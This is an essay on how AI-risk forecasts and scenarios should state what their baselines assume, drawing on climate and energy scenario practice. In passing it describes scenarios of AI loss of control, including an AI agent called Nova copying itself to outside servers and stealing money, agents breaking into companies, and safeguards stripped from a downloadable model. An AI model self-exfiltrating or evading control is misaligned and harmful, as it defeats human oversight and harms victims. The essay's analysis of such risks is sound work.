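If a slowdown is impossible, campaigning for one is pointless. Matthew Barnett expected in 2023 that society would regulate AI seriously, but by 2025 he and his co-founders at the automation startup Mechanize had taken this view. In *The future of AI is already written*, Barnett, Besiroglu and Erdil (2025) argue that AI able to replace human workers entirely is inevitable because it will be so useful. They think the only real choice is whether to hasten it or wait for others to build it.

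Barnett and colleagues argue that automation is inevitable and should be hastened, but if some people can hasten it, others can probably delay it. Automation can be inevitable in the long run and still arrive in either 2030 or 2060, and 30 years would make an enormous difference to anyone trying to make AI safe. Kulveit, an AI safety researcher, objects that the argument does not allow for humanity becoming better at acting together. To justify hurrying, Barnett and colleagues also need to show that the automated world would be good. *Water Above the Ocean*, a reply by a blogger who largely agrees that technology shapes society, points out that they spend only a paragraph and a half on this, though they defend inevitability at length.

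Claims of inevitability can also change quickly. In *The Adolescence of Technology*, published in January 2026, Amodei called stopping or even substantially slowing AI "fundamentally untenable". He argued that if one company held back, others would build the technology nearly as fast, and if every democracy held back, authoritarian countries would keep going. He thought AI could be slowed only slightly, by denying those countries advanced chips and using the resulting lead for more careful work. By September he was writing that "We must slow the pace", and in November he announced that his company had delayed a training run. He still considers a full stop infeasible.

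Amodei gives two reasons for the change: AI had been advancing drastically faster since about the summer, and the Hugging Face break-in had shown what groups of AI agents might do. These reasons make slowing down more important without making it easier, so some of what had looked impossible in January depended on what people like Amodei were willing to do. The head of a leading AI company who says that nobody can slow the race is partly predicting their own conduct.

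### Fatalism

Presenting a no-intervention baseline as the expected course may lead readers to conclude that nothing will help. Hausfather and Peters feared this effect when people mistook RCP8.5 for the likely future. Amodei has the same worry about AI and calls the idea that doom is inevitable "a false and self-fulfilling belief". In his November essay, he also rejects the idea that AI carries a fixed chance of disaster, because the chance depends on what people do. His January claim that nobody could substantially slow AI could have a similar effect, since companies that believe it have less reason to try.

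Oldenburg and Papyshev call MIRI's statement of the problem of superintelligence "explicitly fatalistic". The label doesn't fit, because a fatalist thinks nothing people do will matter, and by their own account MIRI expects catastrophe unless governments take drastic action together, and campaigns for that action. Their better criticism is that a choice between a global off switch and extinction leaves little room for other policies. They find the same pattern in Andreessen's manifesto and in a text by the Distributed AI Research Institute, a group concerned with AI's present harms. Each text presents the future as fixed unless people adopt its writers' remedy.

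Oldenburg and Papyshev studied texts, so they can't show how readers react. They say it is unclear how such ideas reach policymakers and suggest interviews to find out. Nobody seems to have measured directly whether reading about an AI catastrophe makes people more fatalistic.

The Harvard survey is weak evidence that the talk did not make respondents give up. After it, 85% strongly agreed that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority, up from 73%, and people who had given up would probably not answer that way. But someone can think that humanity should try and still expect it to fail, and the respondents answered within minutes of hearing a speaker who wanted them to care. A better experiment would give one group a conditional forecast and another group the same forecast without its condition, then ask both, weeks later, whether they thought action would help and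 whether they had taken any.

### Lost credibility

An alarming prediction that doesn't come true can make people ignore the next one. A conditional forecast can have the same effect if the audience has forgotten the condition, as happened with RCP8.5.

Amodei believes that something like this has already happened with AI. He writes that in 2023 and 2024, some of the least sensible voices became the most prominent, used language reminiscent of religion or science fiction, and demanded extreme measures without enough evidence. In his view, this made a backlash inevitable, and by 2025 politicians cared more about AI's opportunities than its risks. The timing is consistent with his account, but the shift has other possible explanations, including a change of government in Washington and the enormous sums companies were investing. He objects to tone and weak evidence as well as exaggeration.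 A person can calmly estimate a 60% chance of catastrophe, and the figure isn't unreasonable just because sensational social media accounts repeat it.

There also seem to be no studies that measure the loss of credibility, but invented numbers can illustrate the trade-off. Suppose each honest warning raises the chance of a response by 10 percentage points, and an exaggerated warning raises it by 12. If events then show that the warning was exaggerated, the next one adds only 5. Two honest warnings add 20 points, while an exaggerated warning and the one after it add 17.

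People who expect disaster within a year may think they won't need their credibility afterward, so those with the shortest timelines are the most tempted to exaggerate. If a prominent forecaster's prediction is wrong, legislators may also stop listening to more careful researchers who never made it.

### The cost of understating the danger

A baseline that is too reassuring can also do harm. Suppose the risk is 20% if governments respond and 60% if they don't. An official who hears only the 20% figure may decide that no new law is necessary. If enough officials do the same, governments won't respond and the risk will be 60%. This can happen even if every official believes the forecast, as long as each assumes that someone else is acting to reduce the risk.

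The two errors also differ in how easily people can correct them. A country that restricts AI too much loses money and delays medical treatments, perhaps for years, and some people who might have lived die. But it can relax the rules when it learns more, whereas nobody can correct a mistake that has led to human extinction. This is a good reason to prepare for dangers that are fairly unlikely, and to tell the public about them.

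Frightened people don't necessarily choose the response a campaigner has in mind, which weakens the case for exaggerating a baseline to create urgency. A government that believes superintelligence is about to arrive might negotiate a halt, or it might decide to build superintelligence first. Barnett and Scher rate a US national project as high-risk for loss of control, war and authoritarian lock-in. They also rate light regulation as high-risk for loss of control, but as medium-risk for war and lock-in.

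## How to state what a baseline assumes

Authors can prevent much of this confusion by saying what their baseline includes. They have four main ways to do this, each with a drawback. They can label the baseline as one where nobody intervenes, without saying how likely it is. They can list the policies in force on a stated date. They can split the scenario wherever people might respond and give each branch a probability. Or they can publish several scenarios with no central one.

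### Labelling a no-intervention baseline

Labelling a baseline takes one sentence and doesn't require a forecast of politics. For years, the US government's energy forecasters have called their long-range figures "projections" and denied that they are predictions. Legal Planet's *Scenarios* (2018), a post on an environmental law blog, explains that the figures assume no change in policy or technology and no oil boycott or revolution in the Middle East, although some such change or event is sure to happen within 10 or 20 years. The figures have done badly as predictions. The post's writer had long been puzzled by the forecasters' insistence on the distinction, so the label evidently needs an explanation.

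"No intervention" also needs a definition. In 2000 the IPCC published a set of scenarios, the predecessors of RCP8.5 and its companions, that included no new climate policy. Girod's thesis *Why six baseline scenarios?* (2006), based partly on interviews with the people who wrote the scenarios, found that these could still include policies that cut emissions but had another purpose, such as research into alternatives to fossil fuels. Under a stricter definition, four of the six main scenarios would not have counted as non-intervention. AI baselines have the same ambiguity. A county that blocks a data center because of its water use also slows AI development a little, and an author has to say whether the baseline includes such decisions.

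Defining a baseline strictly can make a scenario unrealistic. Schenk and Lensink (2007), in *Communicating uncertainty in the IPCC's greenhouse gas emissions scenarios*, point to a scenario from the IPCC's 2000 set in which governments act against acid rain but do nothing about greenhouse gases. They find it implausible that governments would deal with every environmental threat except one. An AI scenario in which the police pursue deepfake fraud but ignore AI agents that break into companies would be just as implausible.

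The main drawback of this remedy is that it gives readers only part of what they need to judge how urgent the danger is. People who repeat the result also tend to leave out the label, as they did with RCP8.5.

### A current-policies baseline for frontier AI

Readers can check the list of policies in a dated current-policies baseline, but its author first has to make several decisions. Here is a short draft for frontier AI, meaning the most capable models at any given time.

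> This baseline covers companies that develop frontier AI in the United States and the European Union, from 5 December 2026 to the end of 2028. It is not a forecast. A law counts if a legislature had enacted it by 5 December 2026, and it applies from its own starting date. New York's and Illinois's laws therefore apply from January 2027, and Illinois's audit requirement from 2028. Bills, undecided lawsuits and proposed treaties don't count. The baseline assumes that companies obey these laws as written, that nobody repeals or weakens them, and that no court strikes them down. A voluntary commitment counts if the company has publicly said what it will do and when. Anthropic's delay of a training run until January and its 14-day wait before using each new frontier model for research both count. The baseline also assumes that companies make no further commitments and that AI keeps improving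 at the pace METR measured in November 2026.

Another reasonable author could decide differently on almost every point.

| Decision | Draft above | Another reasonable author |
|---|---|---|
| Laws that haven't taken effect | Count from their starting date | Don't count, because legislators may still amend them |
| Anthropic's delayed training run | Counts | Counts, because it is already happening |
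| Anthropic's 14-day wait | Counts for every new model | Doesn't count, because the company calls it an experiment and can end it |
| Enforcement | Companies obey the law as written | Companies comply about as well as firms usually do with similar laws |

The draft counts laws that have not yet taken effect because they will do so without any new decision. It uses their text because they are too new for anyone to have learned much from their enforcement. Relying on the text probably makes the laws look more effective than they will be.

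Some of these decisions hardly matter. Lifland estimates that the 14-day wait would postpone the full automation of AI research by about two weeks. Others could decide whether a proposal looks worthwhile. Suppose, with invented figures, that a senator proposes federal audits that would find ten serious flaws a year if companies complied fully, and that Illinois's audits would find six of the same ten. Compared with the draft, which counts Illinois's audits, the federal law would add four flaws found a year in 2028. An author who leaves out laws that haven't started would credit it with all ten.

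Now suppose an author counts the Illinois law but expects audits to find only half the flaws they should. Illinois's audits then find three flaws and the federal audits find five, a gain of two. If the author forgets to apply the same discount to the federal law, the gain rises to seven. Assuming that people will obey only the new law exaggerates how much it adds to the old one.

The draft's last line is there because a current-policies baseline usually includes a technology forecast too. RiEnergia, an Italian energy publication, describes the IEA's Current Policies Scenario as combining existing policies with a cautious view of how quickly people will adopt new energy technology. The IEA's Stated Policies Scenario assumes both more policies and faster adoption, so anyone who attributes the whole gap between the two scenarios to policy may be counting some technological optimism as a policy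 effect.

Governments can repeal the policies a baseline includes. A baseline dated a week before Donald Trump's second inauguration would have included Biden's executive order on AI, but one dated two weeks later would not. The draft assumes no repeals in order to make comparisons, not to predict what governments will do. If repeal looks likely, the author can add a second version in which governments weaken their laws, as climate researchers did in their new High scenario.

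The baseline also becomes less believable the longer it runs. At METR's pace, AI's time horizon would grow from 27 hours to about 2,700 by late 2028, which is more than a year of full-time work. It is hard to imagine AI improving that much while no legislature passes another law. An author could limit the baseline to one year, or replace it every six months, but a short baseline would not help much in judging a treaty that would take three years to negotiate.

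### Branches with probabilities

People's responses depend on what happens in the scenario, so an author can't list them all in advance. Existing rules and commitments already determine some of them. Unemployment benefits rise in a recession without a new law, and an AI company may already have promised to pause if a model becomes too dangerous. A current-policies baseline can include these responses, but not a new law that a legislature would pass after an accident.

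A branching scenario can include that law if the author puts the accident first. Suppose there is a 40% chance of a serious AI accident in the next three years. The chance of a strong law is 50% after an accident and 10% without one. Then

P(strong law) = 0.4 × 0.5 + 0.6 × 0.1 = 0.26

If the chance of a strong law is 26%, and the risk of catastrophe is 30% without one and 10% with one, the overall risk is 0.74 × 0.3 + 0.26 × 0.1, or about 25%. These numbers are invented, and the calculation is simplified by treating the law as the only way the accident affects the risk.

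Nobody knows whether the chance of a law after an accident is 50%, since there have been few serious AI accidents to learn from, but the author can try other values. If the chance is anywhere from 20% to 80%, the overall risk stays between 22% and 27%, so in this example the guess barely affects the answer. It would matter much more if the law cut the risk from 60% to 5%, because the overall risk could then be anywhere from 39% to 52%. Publishing the range shows readers how much the result depends on the political guess.

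If each of the four responses can be absent, failing or effective, there are 81 branches, even before counting differences in timing or order. Authors have to merge or drop most of them, and readers can't easily tell which ones.

Schenk and Lensink worry that numerical probabilities draw readers' attention to the most ordinary future and away from the extremes. They prefer verbal labels, such as "extremely optimistic". Labels are easier to defend than percentages but also easier to misunderstand, as happened with Karnofsky's "nontrivial" chance of avoiding an AI takeover.

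A task group that advised the IPCC (2006) on new scenarios suggested using different methods for different time spans. For the next 20 to 40 years, researchers would build "best-guess" scenarios and estimate probabilities for the main causes of emissions. For a century or more, they would rely mainly on a few contrasting storylines, though the group didn't rule out using probabilities as well. AI forecasters could do something similar over much shorter periods. They can reasonably estimate how likely Congress is to pass an AI law in 2027, but an estimate for 2035 would depend on who is in power and what AI has done by then.

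### Several scenarios with no central one

*Advanced AI* (Özcan, Juijn and colleagues, 2025), from the Centre for Future Generations, a think tank in Brussels, presents five scenarios, each with two endings. The Centre considered giving likelihoods for them but decided against it, because it wanted policymakers to think about each future and the decisions that could lead there rather than about which was most probable.

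The team began with 25 factors that could shape the future of AI and reduced them to nine yes-or-no questions, such as whether AI can speed up AI research at least threefold. Nine such questions have 512 possible combinations of answers. The team discarded those it found inconsistent, implausible or irrelevant, grouped the rest into about ten stories, and revised them with the help of 20 outside experts. (The Government Office for Science built its British scenarios in a similar way.)

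This procedure doesn't produce a representative sample of futures. For example, the team left out futures in which anyone can download powerful models but nobody misuses them on a large scale, "not because it is unlikely" but because misuse matters more to policymakers. As with the British set, readers can't estimate probabilities by counting scenarios.

Özcan and colleagues list four "baseline assumptions" at the start of each scenario, and some of them are political. In the Diplomacy scenario, they assume that a crisis leads to international cooperation and that public concern pushes governments to act. In Take-off, they assume that the race for supremacy overrides safety. The same kind of event therefore has very different effects. In Diplomacy, an AI agent called Nova copies itself to outside servers and steals about $140,000, and within weeks AI safety tops diplomatic agendas. In Take-off,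 the world narrowly avoids a biological attack by terrorists using AI, but the race continues.

The scenarios include no theory of why the smaller incident changed more, because the authors chose the political reaction in advance and said so. That is good practice, but it means neither scenario is evidence about how governments react to incidents.

The lists of assumptions don't cover every response. Those for the Plateau scenario concern training data, the limits of AI agents, slow adoption and a shortage of funding, but one of its endings, Decentralised Mayhem, includes a large public backlash. A research collective breaks the safeguards on a downloadable model, hackers use the unprotected copies for a wave of cyberattacks, and people protest in major capitals. The United States, the EU and China hastily ban the publication of large models, but nobody can recall the copies already online.

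The Centre for Future Generations considered backlash as one of its 25 factors. It set a very high bar, defining backlash as more than 70% of American, European and Chinese citizens wanting to shut down AI progress completely. It then left backlash out of the final nine because it saw it as a cause of other factors on the list, such as a treaty. This avoids counting the same development twice, but makes the Centre's view of public opinion harder to find.

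The team treated laboratory restraint similarly. One factor it discarded was a company crossing a danger threshold in its own safety policy, which in theory should force the company to pause. The team was unsure whether the company would stop or find a way to continue. Anyone drafting a current-policies baseline faces the same choice between assuming that a company will keep its commitments and assuming that it will do what seems most probable.

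Because the assumptions are specific and dated, readers can compare them with events. The team stopped adding material in April 2025. In the Plateau scenario, AI progress has slowed by late 2026, but METR's November measurements showed no slowdown. Progress could still stall later, but the scenario's timetable is already wrong. Readers can drop the scenario or move its dates without waiting for a new edition.

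### Do readers leave the likelihoods blank?

Climate researchers have tried hard to publish sets of scenarios without favouring any one of them. When the IPCC prepared its 2000 set, the writing team agreed that there would be no "best guess" and no business-as-usual scenario. It chose four storylines partly because an even number leaves no middle one for readers to treat as the most likely.

Readers still favoured particular scenarios. Schenk and Lensink cite a popular book that took the most fossil-fuel-intensive version of the storyline to be business as usual. Some of the people who wrote the scenarios described a more moderate one as "dynamics-as-usual". When the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries, planned its next environmental outlook, policymakers from every member except the Netherlands reportedly asked for a single reference scenario.

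The scenarios were named with codes such as A2 and B1, which didn't show what each scenario assumed. Girod found that the team avoided descriptive names mainly because it feared governments would never agree on them. Calling B1 "sustainability" would have made it clear that this supposed baseline contained a good deal of intervention.

Energy scenarios had a similar reception in 2025. The IEA wrote in *In a volatile world, energy security takes centre stage* (2025) that there was "no single storyline" and that none of its scenarios was a forecast. It did not rank them by likelihood, which left readers free to do so. Carbon Brief's *IEA*, a news article about the same outlook, treats the Stated Policies Scenario as the expected course, since its headline has fossil fuel use peaking before 2030 unless governments abandon their stated policies. NCEA's *The return of realism in global oil forecasts*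 instead welcomes the Current Policies Scenario as a remedy for outlooks that had ignored the path "actually unfolding". The Institute for Energy Research, an advocacy group, writes that in this scenario the IEA "expects" oil to reach 113 million barrels a day by 2050.

These examples show that leaving out likelihoods doesn't reliably stop people from adding their own. They can't show how often this happens, because readers who heed the warning don't write articles about it. They also don't show that stating probabilities would have worked better, since people can ignore those too, just as they ignore alternative scenarios. *How energy and emission projections and scenarios distort climate debate*, a RenewEconomy opinion piece about Australia, complains that critics seized on the baseline and seemed not to notice the other scenarios or the baseline's unrealistic assumptions.

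The IPCC sensibly refused to name a central case because it concluded that no scenario can be central for every use. One of its earlier scenarios was in the middle of the range for world population, economic growth and carbon dioxide emissions, but not for some of its regional assumptions. An AI scenario can likewise have a typical pace of technical progress and very unusual politics, so an author who calls it "central" should say in what respect.

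Still, if readers are going to choose a favourite, the author's rough ranking is probably better than theirs, because the author knows which assumptions were hard to justify. Parson (2008), in *Useful global-change scenarios*, argues that scenario developers owe users "extreme transparency" when those users are too varied to help develop the scenarios. For AI scenarios, that could include saying which one the authors find least likely, and why.

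Authors who refuse to give likelihoods can still imply one inadvertently. The Centre for Future Generations' *The future of AI* states that "there is no business-as-usual scenario", because even today's AI is enough to transform society and many people underestimate how much society may resist. The press release, titled *'Business-as-usual' AI future is impossible, warns new scenario analysis*, goes further, since "impossible" means a probability of zero. The claim may be nearly right if business as usual means that work and culture hardly change, but it rests on what AI can already do, and five scenarios chosen for their variety can't establish it.

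### One vague sentence, three precise ones

Take the sentence "On the current trajectory, AI companies will lose control of their systems." An author who means it seriously should be able to choose one of these:

- **No-intervention baseline.** "If governments, the public and AI companies take no special action against the danger, at least one company will permanently lose control of a frontier AI system by the end of 2030. We do not estimate how likely it is that nobody acts."
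- **Current-policies baseline.** "If the laws and public commitments in force on 5 December 2026 stay as they are, companies keep to them as written, and nobody adds new ones, at least one company will permanently lose control of a frontier AI system by the end of 2030."
- **Expected course.** "Counting the laws, protests, reactions to accidents and company restraint that we think likely, we put the chance that at least one company permanently loses control of a frontier AI system by the end of 2030 at 25%."

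The 25% and the date are invented. The first two sentences could also include probabilities, since an author may be unsure about the technology even when the politics are held fixed. All three sentences need a definition of "permanently lose control", or people will disagree in 2031 about whether it happened.

The precise versions are longer and make worse headlines, but they also make it harder for an author to avoid deciding what they believe. Someone who is confident of the first sentence may try to write the third and find that they have no idea what number to put in it.
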